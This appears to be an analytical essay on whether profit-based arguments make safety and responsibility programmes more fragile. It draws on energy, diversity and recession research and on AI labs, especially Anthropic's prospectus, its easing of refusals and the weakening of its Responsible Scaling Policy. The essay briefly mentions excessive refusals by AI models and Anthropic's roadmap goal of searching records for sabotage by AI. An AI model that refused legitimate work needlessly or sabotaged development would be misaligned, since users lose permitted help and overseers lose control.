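Households that read about health used 8–10% less electricity than the control group, and the saving lasted all 100 days. Those that read about money also cut their use at first, but the effect shrank sharply after two weeks. By week seven, their use did not differ significantly from the control group's.

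Using less electricity saved about as much money in the last week as in the first, so the financial argument stopped working even though it was still true. Asensio and Delmas suggest that thinking about money may have crowded out other motives, or that people stopped paying attention because the savings were small. Only the first explanation would mean that mentioning money does harm. If the savings were too small to hold people's attention, a company with millions of dollars at stake might respond differently.

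A group that received both messages would have helped to separate these possibilities, but the experiment did not include one. This omission matters because most companies give both kinds of reason, as Stewart and Krieger did at Meta. The sample was also small, with around 40 households per group, and consisted of volunteers.

Other energy research gives more support to financial arguments. *Norms, prices, and commitment*, a review of field experiments, describes evidence that money influences whether people buy electric cars, install solar panels and use less electricity. But moral appeals sometimes work better than small subsidies. In a light-bulb experiment described in *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities*, moral messages reduced simulated energy use by 4.6%, while a $1 subsidy, worth 29% of the average price, reduced it by 1.8%.

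Installing solar panels takes one decision, whereas turning off the lights takes effort every day. A safety programme involves both, because a company sets it up once and then has to fund it again in every budget. An argument that works well for the launch may therefore be less useful later. This is only an analogy, but it fits the cost message, which worked for two weeks and then stopped working.

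### Job applicants and the people who choose them

The research on diversity programmes is directly about companies, but most of it measures how people react to a company rather than what the company does. *The business case for diversity backfires* (Georgeac and Rattan, 2023) reports five experiments with 2,530 people in total. Participants read a prospective employer's statement on diversity and said how much they would expect to belong there.

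| Participants | Number |
|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ professionals | 151 |
| Job seekers in science and engineering, women and men | 371 |
| Women in science and engineering | 509 |
| African American students | 480 |
| African American and white students | 1,019 |

LGBTQ+ professionals, women in science and engineering, and African American students all expected to belong less after reading a business case than after reading a fairness case, and this made them less interested in the job. They worried that the company would judge them by stereotypes about their group. The results for men and white students were less consistent.

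The fairness case also did harm. Georgeac said on *Busted*, a podcast from the Institute for Gender and the Economy, that it did between a third and a half as much damage as the business case. Some of the experiments included a statement that gave no reason, and that statement did best.

These results don't transfer easily to safety. A business case for diversity bothers applicants because it presents their identity as an asset to the company, and a business case for testing products doesn't involve their identity. It could still put off people who care about safety for its own sake. A company would then find hiring harder, and fewer of its staff would care enough to resign if it later closed the programme. Both effects would make the programme easier to drop, but participants in these experiments didn't have to decide whether to drop a programme.

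Williams, in *The Social Psychology of Inclusion*, found that decision-makers were less likely to select a Black job candidate after reading a business case for diversity than after reading about civil rights law. The legal argument may have made participants think about lawsuits, so the result doesn't show that a purely moral argument would have done better than the business case.

*What Is Good Isn't Always Fair* (Trawalter, Driskell and Davidson, 2016) found that white participants liked the argument that diversity is good for organisations and expected the argument to work, but hearing it led them to define diversity more broadly. A company that broadened its definition could report progress without employing more people from the groups it originally meant to help, much as HSBC kept a net-zero target while changing what the target covered.

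*Happy Talk* cites contrary evidence from earlier studies, which found, with some caveats, that rhetoric about the value of diversity reduced discrimination and increased employees' support for diversity initiatives. So a positive argument can persuade employees even if it makes some applicants uneasy.

### Executives who believe that responsibility pays

Advocates of the business case usually assume that evidence of profit will convince executives, and that convinced executives will spend money. In *Ideology and the Micro-foundations of CSR*, Hafenbrädl and Waeger (2017) tested both assumptions in four studies and found evidence against both.

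Managers who believed in the business case tended to do so because of what the researchers call fair market ideology, a tendency to idealise the market economy. Someone who thinks markets are basically fair will expect good conduct to earn a good return. But according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, these executives were also less interested in investing in responsible projects, because they felt less of the moral outrage that such projects are meant to address. IESE Insight, from the business school where Hafenbrädl teaches, describes this combination of beliefs as fairly typical of executives.

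In a 2015 survey of Harvard Business School alumni, 76% of those in senior executive positions thought a more diverse workforce improved financial performance. But researchers have rarely found such an improvement, according to an article republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership.

Of these experiments and surveys, Hafenbrädl and Waeger's studies are the closest to the people who make the decisions. But they don't show that making a business case weakens anyone's commitment. Idealising markets seems to produce both the belief in profit and the lack of interest in spending, which is the selection problem again, within one person. An executive who doesn't idealise markets might accept a good business case and remain just as angry about the harm.

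*There Is No Business Case For Social & Cultural Advancement* (Patti, 2020) quotes Sarah Kaplan, a management professor, as saying that people who believe in the business case are more likely to call diversity efforts ineffective, and to support dropping them, when a company's performance declines. She attributes this to the argument teaching people to judge a programme by economic measures. Her claim directly addresses what happens in a reversal, but Patti quotes the conclusion without the data behind it, so it deserves less weight than the experiments.

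### What companies kept in the 2008–09 recession

Recessions are a useful test of what managers protect, because they put many companies under financial pressure at once. Some anecdotes from the last big recession support making a business case. In IndustryWeek's *Finding the Business Case for Diversity* (2010), the researcher Mary Ann Downey said that several major companies had cut diversity funding because they did not want to look frivolous. Downey thought this showed that investors still saw diversity as "nice to have" rather than a business necessity, which would mean that programmes suffered because their business case was too weak.

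*Managing Responsibly in Tough Economic Times* (Bansal, Jiang and Jung, 2015) reports a compatible result. During the recession, firms held on to strategic responsibility programmes better than tactical ones. Strategic programmes need large resources, long time horizons and changes to how a firm is organised, while tactical ones can be started and stopped quickly.

Porter and Kramer would say that the strategic programmes lasted because they were closer to the core business. But a programme that has reshaped a company is also harder to remove, and that may be why they survived. A moral programme built just as deeply into the organisation might have lasted equally well.

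Flammer and Ioannou's *Strategic Management during the Financial Crisis* (2021) isolated financial pressure better by comparing firms whose long-term debt fell due shortly before credit became scarce with firms whose debt fell due shortly after. The timing was largely luck, so the two groups should otherwise have been similar. Firms that had to borrow at the higher rates cut staff and capital spending but maintained their investment in research and social responsibility.

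This counts against the idea that companies always treat responsibility as a luxury. Managers apparently thought it was worth keeping even when borrowing was expensive, whereas Meta decided otherwise about its Responsible Innovation team in 2022. However, a credit shock makes everything more expensive to fund and need not reduce the return on responsibility in particular, so the firms may have kept these programmes because they still had a business case.

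Neither study randomly varied the reasons firms gave for their programmes. The studies help show which programmes last, but they can't show whether a moral argument would have made the same programme last longer.

### How employees win managers' support

Employees who want their company to start a programme are usually advised to argue for it in financial terms. Downey's account suggests that this is because managers under pressure find it hard to defend spending when the only justification is that it is the right thing to do.

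Mayer, Ong and colleagues (2019) tested this advice in *The Money or the Morals?*. They found that employees could win managers' support for a social issue with moral language tied to the organisation's own values, apparently because managers then expected to feel guilty if they did nothing. Moral language without that connection was less persuasive.

This weakens the case for arguing from profit, because it suggests that employees can sometimes get a programme approved with the argument they believe. It also depends on the company having stated values that managers take seriously, so an employee of a firm that talks only about returns would have less to appeal to. These studies did not test whether people who support a colleague's proposal would keep paying for it through several bad years, which is much harder.

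### A study of both effects

A profit argument may make a programme more likely to start, but it may also reduce the loss that people will later accept to keep it. The research is consistent with both effects, though the evidence for each is indirect. Financial reasons influence large one-off purchases, but Mayer and colleagues found that moral reasons can also persuade managers. The studies in Haifa and Los Angeles, where financial motives faded or backfired, were of parents and households rather than companies.

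Even if both effects are real, the profit argument could leave more programmes running. In the earlier example it left 25, compared with 15 for the moral argument, assuming it did not weaken the 20 committed boards, 15 of which kept their programmes. If it did weaken them, the advantage would shrink, but it would disappear only if the number of committed boards keeping their programmes fell from 15 to five, a loss of two-thirds. A smaller loss would be enough if the profit argument had won over only a few extra boards.

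Measuring both effects would require a study with two separate random assignments. Researchers could offer a workplace safety programme to several hundred managers who control their own budgets, such as factory or shop managers. Each manager would hear a moral argument, a profit argument, both, or a plain description of the programme. The share of each group that signed up would show which argument was best at getting programmes started.

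The researchers would need to randomise again among the managers who had signed up. Tracking which programmes survived would not be enough, because the profit argument might have attracted managers who cared less about safety. Regardless of the argument they first heard, half the managers would receive monthly reports on the money saved and the other half on the injuries prevented. Any later difference between the halves would come from the reports, not from who had joined.

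After a year, the researchers would make the programme unprofitable by gradually withdrawing a subsidy, and record the loss at which each manager gave it up. That would measure the loss a board will accept, which the worked example assumed to be $10 million a year. They would also need to keep recording for some time after the subsidy ended, since the cost message in Los Angeles looked effective for the first two weeks.

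Such a study would need about 390 programmes in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 60% to 50%. Too few big companies are willing to let researchers experiment on their boards, but a few retail chains could supply enough shops.

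## How AI labs argue that safety pays

Anthropic is the AI lab most closely associated with the claim that safety is good for business. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left OpenAI to start it, partly because they thought OpenAI emphasized commercial products too much. Kahn (2025) reports in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that the company soon found what Dario called "synergies" between its safety work and what businesses wanted to buy. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said. By then Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers for Claude, its family of models.

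Some safety research is also useful to customers. Anthropic studies how to make a model follow people's intentions and how to work out why it gave a particular answer, and a bank that uses Claude for its accounts cares about both. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, also thinks that selling to businesses gives the company better incentives than selling to consumers. A consumer app funded by advertising earns more the longer people use it, so its owner is tempted to make it addictive.

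Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, made the claim more strongly in a Stanford interview published by McDowell (2026). "It's actually really good for business to be safe," she said, and until recently she had seen no conflict between the two. She said that now "the tension is about time", because models are improving faster than Anthropic can work out how dangerous they are. She found it "uncomfortable" to tell customers they had to wait for a model they wanted.

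She defined safety to include preventing chemical and biological weapons, cyber warfare and harm to children. But when she explained why businesses want safe models, she gave the narrower examples of harmful outputs and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). A bank loses money if Claude invents a figure in its accounts, but not directly if a stranger uses Claude to help make a weapon.

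Dario has also described safety as a burden. In February 2026 he said that Anthropic was under enormous commercial pressure and made things even harder for itself "because we have all this safety stuff", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. The burden and the synergies can both be real if some safety work attracts customers and some only costs money.

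Other labs have made similar arguments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the TED conference in 2025 that a good product is a safe product, because people won't use an AI agent that they fear might empty their bank account. Google, which owns Google DeepMind, made a more general version of the argument long before it sold AI models. Its founders told investors in a 2004 prospectus that shareholders would do better in the long run with a company that did good, even if it gave up some short-term gains. They included the motto "Don't Be Evil" in the same document. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the motto was never legally binding and that critics accuse Google of abandoning it.

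### What Anthropic told investors

In October 2026 Anthropic had to describe the benefits and costs of its safety work to potential investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires before a company can sell shares to the public. The sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The prospectus is better evidence than an interview because investors can sue if it is misleading. But lawyers list every risk they can think of in these documents, so a warning doesn't mean the company expects the event to happen.

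Anthropic says that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract enterprises. It also warns that delaying or limiting its models could slow it relative to rivals. Both can be true, since customers may like a careful supplier and still leave if its products arrive late.

The prospectus lists other ways safety could cost Anthropic money. The company says its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It was already in a dispute with the Pentagon because it had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that this dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. Refusing a use on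 safety grounds could therefore drive away some of the businesses that safety is supposed to attract.

Carelessness could also cost a lab money. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes Anthropic's warning that its models may develop too quickly for its safety measures, leading to accidents, regulation and a damaged reputation. Anthropic adds that a serious accident involving another lab's model could also hurt it. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want careful rivals, but it also weakens the business case for its own precautions, which can't protect it from the effects of another lab's accident.

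The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the prospectus section by section in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to sound like a normal company. If so, Anthropic was presenting responsibility as self-interest to reassure shareholders, which is the opposite of what Friedman complained about. The prospectus would then be a poor guide to how much the founders would sacrifice, although it might shape what the new shareholders expect.

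### The price of a delay

Anthropic also disclosed that models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue, which it put at $17.0 billion on its website for the share sale. The new models therefore earned at least $13.6 billion that quarter, or just over $1 billion a week.

A week's delay would cost much less than that, because most customers would keep using the older models while they waited. If they spent 90% as much on the older models, Anthropic would lose about $105 million a week. If they spent only half as much, it would lose about $520 million. Over three months, it would lose $1.4 billion in the first case and $6.8 billion in the second. Which assumption is closer depends mostly on what rivals are selling at the time, and a delay costs little if nobody else has a better model.

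Anthropic billed about 83% of its 2025 revenue by usage, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). Customers who pay this way can send their next request to another lab's model without waiting for a subscription to run out.

Rapid growth makes waiting even more expensive. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. If a month's delay set that growth path back by a month, revenue would be about 12%, or roughly $2 billion a quarter, lower than otherwise until the company caught up.

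Safety staff are cheap compared with delays. A thousand researchers at $1 million each would cost $1 billion a year, as much as a two-week delay on the pessimistic assumption or a ten-week delay on the optimistic one. Microsoft seems to have made a similar comparison when it closed its Ethics and Society team in 2023. Because a lab can employ many safety researchers without giving up much, its willingness to hold back a model when they ask is a better test of its commitment.

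Anthropic's IPO filing shows who can pause a release. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advised investors to ask whether those people would still have that authority after the company missed a revenue target. The founders' voting control may help protect that authority, but the filing can't show how they would use their control in a bad year.

### Who benefits from safety work

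The argument that safety pays is easier to judge if we ask who gains from each kind of safety work.

| Safety work | What customers gain | What outsiders gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Fewer mistakes in their own work | Less harm from those mistakes |
| Resistance to misuse | A chatbot that doesn't leak secrets or embarrass them | Fewer crimes and weapons made with the model's help |
| Data protection | Confidentiality | Privacy for the customers' own clients |
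| Delaying or limiting a model | Usually nothing but a wait | Time to prepare for its dangers |
| Securing a model against foreign states | Very little | Protection from a government with a stolen copy |
| Publishing unfavourable findings | Some help in choosing a supplier | Warning of risks they may face |

Buyers want reliability. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* describes a survey of 820 buyers in the first half of 2026, in which 55% named reliability and hallucinations as a challenge in adopting AI. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers chose Claude because they trusted it to do what they asked. However, a model that makes fewer mistakes is a better product, so a lab with no interest in safety would also try to build one.

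The evidence that preventing misuse pays is mixed. Many business customers supported Anthropic's case by saying that Claude was harder to trick into producing hate speech or revealing company secrets. But filters that stop dangerous requests also stop some harmless ones, which customers dislike. In September 2026 Anthropic loosened the safeguards on Fable and Mythos, its most capable models, after complaints about how often they refused. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and about 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users.

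Interrupting fewer people may not have put outsiders at greater risk. If Anthropic had become better at telling a nurse from a would-be poisoner, it could interrupt fewer people and still stop the same attacks. But the figures can't show whether that happened, because they count interruptions and not the dangerous requests that got through. Customers notice when they are mistakenly refused, but they have no way of noticing when a refusal stops someone else from building a weapon.

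Customers also care about data protection. In Futurum's survey, 53% of buyers named security and data protection as a challenge. Protecting customers' data can conflict with preventing misuse. Anthropic at first required businesses using its new models to let it store their data so it could monitor for misuse. Mowshowitz lists this requirement among the likely reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. Anthropic then introduced a way to monitor use without storing the data, similar to a system OpenAI had recently previewed. If Anthropic's new system catches as much misuse as the old one, commercial pressure led to a better safeguard.

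There is much less evidence that customers reward the other three kinds of work. Daniela Amodei's account of holding back a model suggests that customers can agree with the reason and still want access. She imagined one saying, "We all believe in cyber defense, but I really want access to that model."

Securing a model against a foreign government is even harder to sell. Claude would work just as well for an insurance company if a foreign intelligence service had copied it, and the buyers in Futurum's survey who worried about security were presumably thinking of their own data. The lab has a commercial reason to guard its models, because a thief could use a copy to compete with it. But the lab would lose only that business, while a hostile state could use the copy to attack other people's hospitals and power grids.

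Publishing bad news about a model may help a lab's reputation with experts, but rivals and journalists can also use the news against the lab. Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, but it still raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low" and said there were probably similar problems it didn't know about.

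A lab that found the same gap and kept quiet would have avoided the headline. Companies that missed their climate targets had the same incentive to keep quiet.

### Purchases for safety and for capability

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic had about a third of the enterprise market, ahead of OpenAI with 25% and Google with about 20%. OpenAI disputes those figures. Even if they are right, they don't show that businesses chose Anthropic for safety, because Claude was also unusually good at writing code.

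The customers Kahn interviewed mostly talked about what Claude could do. Figma, a design software company, chose it for a new product because of the code it wrote. IBM liked how it handled old programming languages. The drug company Novo Nordisk used it to cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from 12–15 weeks to 10–15 minutes, and Microsoft found it better than OpenAI's models at spreadsheets and presentations. Safety most clearly influenced the purchase at Salesforce, whose customers in finance and health care pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure.

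Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Safety may partly explain that focus, if Dario Amodei is right about incentives, but that is different from saying Anthropic leads because customers pay extra for a safer model.

Safety may matter to many businesses only up to a point. A hospital might reject any model that fails its security review and then buy the most capable one that passes. The lab would earn nothing extra by exceeding the review's requirements. This would explain why customers ask about security so often and then praise something else. It would also mean that labs get most of the commercial benefit of safety by reaching a basic level, which several of them can do.

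Prices could eventually show how much buyers will pay for safety. Rival models were considerably cheaper than Claude in late 2025, and Kahn thought companies accepted the difference because even a slight gain in accuracy was worth the extra cost. If the models became equally capable and businesses still paid more for Claude, the premium would be some evidence that they valued safety, though it could also reflect brand loyalty or the trouble of switching. The models have not yet been similar enough in capability for long enough to test this. Customers move quickly to new models, which suggests that capability still matters most to them.

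### How one lab's standards could spread

Supporters of the argument can accept all this and still think it is right overall. Anthropic's founders believed that powerful AI would arrive whether or not careful labs helped build it, so careful labs had to stay among the leaders. Revenue pays for the computing power and researchers that this requires. Safety work that no customer would buy then has an indirect business case, because profitable work pays for it.

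Whether revenue makes AI safer depends on how managers spend it. Revenue pays for more powerful models as well as safety research, and Mowshowitz thinks the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use AI to speed up AI development. A company could spend heavily on safety research and still increase the danger faster than the research reduces it.

Customers can also punish failure. Because they pay mostly by usage, a business that lost confidence in Claude after an accident could stop spending almost at once. This flexibility already makes delays expensive for the lab, and it would do the same for a scandal if customers heard about it and could move to a lab they trusted more.

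The most ambitious part of the argument is the "race to the top", the idea that if Anthropic adopts a higher standard and shows that a company can succeed under it, rivals will copy it so as not to look worse. In its *voluntary commitments*, Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "a model for industry-wide safety standards". The policy is a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and the safeguards they trigger.

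Suppose two labs compete and a safety feature costs each of them $20 million a year. Customers worth $50 million a year in profit would move from a lab without the feature to one with it. The first lab to adopt it gains $30 million, and its rival loses $50 million. The rival can win those customers back for $20 million, so it copies the feature. After that, neither lab will drop it alone, because saving $20 million would cost $50 million in lost profit.

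Both labs are now safer, although each earns $20 million less than when neither had the feature. The standard holds without a regulator, but only while customers care enough. If the customers who would switch were worth $15 million instead of $50 million, each lab would earn more by dropping the feature, whatever the other did. And if the feature annoyed customers, as mistaken refusals do, the same competition would push both labs to weaken it.

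The example suggests that labs will most readily copy safety measures that customers can see and want. Systems for monitoring misuse without storing data fit this pattern, although Anthropic seems to have followed OpenAI in that case. It is less clear why labs would copy precautions that protect outsiders.

### Regulation as another explanation

OpenAI and Google DeepMind do seem to have copied some of Anthropic's safety practices. Both have frameworks that resemble Anthropic's policy, and the order of publication fits the idea of a race to the top. Anthropic published in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

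But *Two Anthropics* (2026), an essay on the company's founding ideas, points out that the labs may have been responding separately to similar pressure from regulators. The dates fit that explanation too. The British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and Google DeepMind had released its own days earlier.

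Both explanations can be true. The British government's guidance for the first summit recommended "responsible capability scaling", which is very close to the name of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic may have influenced its rivals by giving governments something to ask for. That would be an achievement, but customers would have had little to do with it, and the frameworks might weaken if governments lost interest.

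Similar documents also don't prove similar conduct. Anthropic replaced part of its own policy with looser terms in February 2026, so rivals that had copied it were following a standard that could be loosened as well as tightened. *Two Anthropics* proposes comparing how quickly labs copy each other's safety practices with how quickly they match each other's capabilities. It argues that by May 2026 capabilities were spreading faster, and that safety had become a constraint on Anthropic instead of a lasting advantage. The comparison is sensible, but the essay measures neither speed, and its main examples are Anthropic's political disputes.

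OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers is a better example for Anthropic's side. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model over similar dangers earlier that year, and neither restriction was something most customers wanted. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic's example or may have had the same fears about its own model. It was also trying to reassure governments before its own share sale.

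### Harm that investors don't bear

Even a successful race to the top would not account for harm that neither customers nor investors pay for. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that Anthropic had said little about the risks to everyone else. This is partly because a prospectus is meant to protect people who buy the shares. But the business case for safety has the same limit, because a company can lose no more than it is worth, however much harm it causes.

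Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic accident.

Some critics think even these warnings are advertising, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) calls this accusation "doom marketing". Marketing may explain some of the publicity, but it is a poor explanation for safeguards that annoy paying customers or for a long dispute with the Pentagon.

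Anthropic's proposals suggest that it doesn't expect the market to reward a pause. If customers preferred a lab that waited, Anthropic could slow down alone and take business from its rivals. Instead, in June 2026 it said the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that Anthropic's peers around the world agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Mowshowitz found the same condition in the prospectus, where Anthropic accepted outside evaluators but treated most other steps to slow development as useful only if the whole industry took them. Google DeepMind similarly wrote in its 2025 framework that some safeguards would protect society only if all the relevant companies adopted them.

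## AI safety commitments weakened when they became costly

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to stop training or releasing models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise and said it could follow its own strictest recommendations only if rivals did too. By then eleven other companies had published similar frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, an AI policy research group.

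### The promise to pause

Anthropic built the policy from if-then commitments. If a model could do something dangerous, such as help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 includes filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and controls that make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly blank because the models that would need them were several generations away.

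Anthropic committed to pausing if a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He joined Anthropic full-time in 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explains that one aim was to make safeguards urgent, since a company would be embarrassed to lack a safeguard it had publicly called necessary. He also hoped that governments would turn the labs' practices into rules. He says he never counted on labs voluntarily stopping for long.

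The promise was easy to make in 2023, when Anthropic's models could do little more than chat. Karnofsky already thought that labs could not protect their weights from state-backed thieves if powerful AI arrived very soon. He supported the goal anyway, expecting the labs to "figure something out" if time ran short. The promise was much like a distant emissions target, except that its deadline was a level of capability instead of a year.

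### An exception that grew

From the beginning, Anthropic's promise had an exception based on rivals' actions. Williams and Freund found that the first version limited it to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help to stop. The second version, of October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic said it would also press the US government to act.

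In principle, Anthropic could have set aside any of its commitments if a rival was careless enough. But using this exception would have been awkward. METR had proposed in 2023 that a lab in this position should tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Having to make such an announcement would give a lab good reason to try other options first.

Anthropic also relaxed the policy in smaller ways, listed at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024 it extended the time allowed between full rounds of safety tests from three months to six, after finishing the latest round three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time its models reached the current one. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders, and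 later that month it put the ASL-3 protections into effect.

Anthropic said it made the last change because few employees could steal the weights and theft was not the main danger at that level. Karnofsky adds that stopping theft by technical staff with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both explanations may be right, but a requirement is a weak constraint if the company can relax it a few days before it applies.

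### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The last column of the table gives rough estimates of how demanding each commitment would be, based mostly on what Anthropic and Karnofsky have said about the work involved.

| Commitment | Status in version 3.0 | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards are inadequate, whatever rivals do | Dropped | Possibly Anthropic's place among the leading labs |
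| Written case that it has reduced the risks from misaligned models, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Dropped | Mostly staff time |
| Safety levels beyond the next one | Dropped | Little until models reach them |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Now a recommendation to the whole industry | A pause, perhaps for years |
| Delay until it has contained catastrophic risk | Contingent on competitors | Fairly small in the cases where it still applies |
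| ASL-3 filters and security | Kept | "Reasonable", according to Anthropic |
| An officer in charge of the policy, anonymous reporting and a yearly outside check on procedures | Kept | Staff time |
| Risk Reports every three to six months | Added | Staff time and some bad publicity |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Added | Depends on the goals Anthropic sets |
| Serious effort to match a rival's better safeguard | Added | About what the rival paid, or less |

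A Risk Report covers Anthropic's public models and its riskier internal ones. The company must estimate the overall danger and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. If it argues partly that rivals' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the report covers a very capable model and the company has removed important information from the public version.

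Anthropic's Roadmap is a list of safety goals with target dates. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of sabotage. Anthropic grades its own progress and says the goals are "not hard commitments".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it lost its lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make that argument, it would wait until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

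A lab loses least by waiting in these situations, because it either has a long lead or has rivals who are all careful too. But Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the leading US labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic has not promised any delay if a rival that close has weak or unknown safeguards.

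Anthropic has updated the policy four times since February, and none of the updates restored the pause commitment. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought best. An update later that month gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, in July, required that at least 200 employees see the complete Risk Reports, instead of everyone with regular clearance. It also required Anthropic to disclose when it had removed something from the public version.

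### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) said its capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Anthropic also noted that more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

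This is a good reason to doubt Anthropic's hope that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but a weaker reason to drop the pause. When Anthropic was unsure in May 2025 whether its models needed ASL-3 safeguards, it assumed they did. A lab can handle uncertainty that way as long as it can afford the safeguards. The uncertainty became a serious problem only when the cautious assumption might have stopped the company's work.

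Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act and now cared more about competitiveness. Karnofsky concedes that this was not new. Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic's efforts to campaign for regulation had fallen short, and that its own argument implied it should campaign harder. Anthropic has since done more. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include limits on how quickly AI can improve itself.

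Anthropic's strongest reason is that no company can build some of the safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest of its five security levels, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but said this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. That is more honest than weakening a target while keeping its name, as some companies did with their climate targets.

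RAND's finding is about level five, but the standard Anthropic turned into an industry recommendation is mostly level four. The case against promising level four rests more on Karnofsky's judgement. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to secure them against state-backed attackers by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting sales so severely that the effect would be similar.

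Anthropic argues more broadly that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If it stopped and others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The argument depends on what the other labs would do. Karnofsky thought several companies close behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity instead of a warning. He didn't name the companies, and nobody has tested the claim.

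### Pressure to find nothing dangerous

Karnofsky argues that the pause commitment was making Anthropic's risk assessments worse. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required it to pause or slow down, which he thought could be "extremely damaging to the company". He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he had helped to create the pressure and wanted to remove it.

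The pressure matters more because the evidence is ambiguous. An evaluator who thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has crossed a threshold still has to answer yes or no, and a yes could force the company to pause. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two thresholds for automating research. It admitted that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Crossing the lower threshold would have required only the written case about misalignment, while crossing the higher one might have forced a pause.

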